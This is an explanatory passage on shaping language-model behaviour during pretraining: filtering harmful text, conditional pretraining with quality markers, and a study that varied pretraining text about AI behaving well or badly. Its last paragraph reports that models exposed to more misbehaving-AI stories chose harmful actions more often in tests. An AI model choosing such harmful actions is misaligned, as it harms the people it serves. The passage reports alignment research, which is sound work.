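Tuning is meant to correct behavior that a model has already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens. An alternative is to change what the model learns during pretraining.

The simplest method is to remove unwanted text from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Ngo and colleagues, who used a language model to find documents likely to lead to harmful phrases and deleted them. The resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Efforts to reduce toxicity can also make a model worse at handling text from minority groups, because toxic writing often mentions them.

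In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues kept unwanted text in the training data but labelled it. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and a marker before the segment indicated whether the rating was good or bad. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, then generated text starting from the "good" marker. This greatly reduced unwanted output while largely preserving the model's abilities, and it worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The models were small, and the method depends on the scorer's accuracy.

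If post-training selects an assistant character from those the model has learned to simulate, stories and articles about AI in the pretraining text could also influence which character is selected. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) tested this by varying how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in tests, while those trained on more text about well-behaved AI chose them less often. Post-training reduced the difference but did not remove it.
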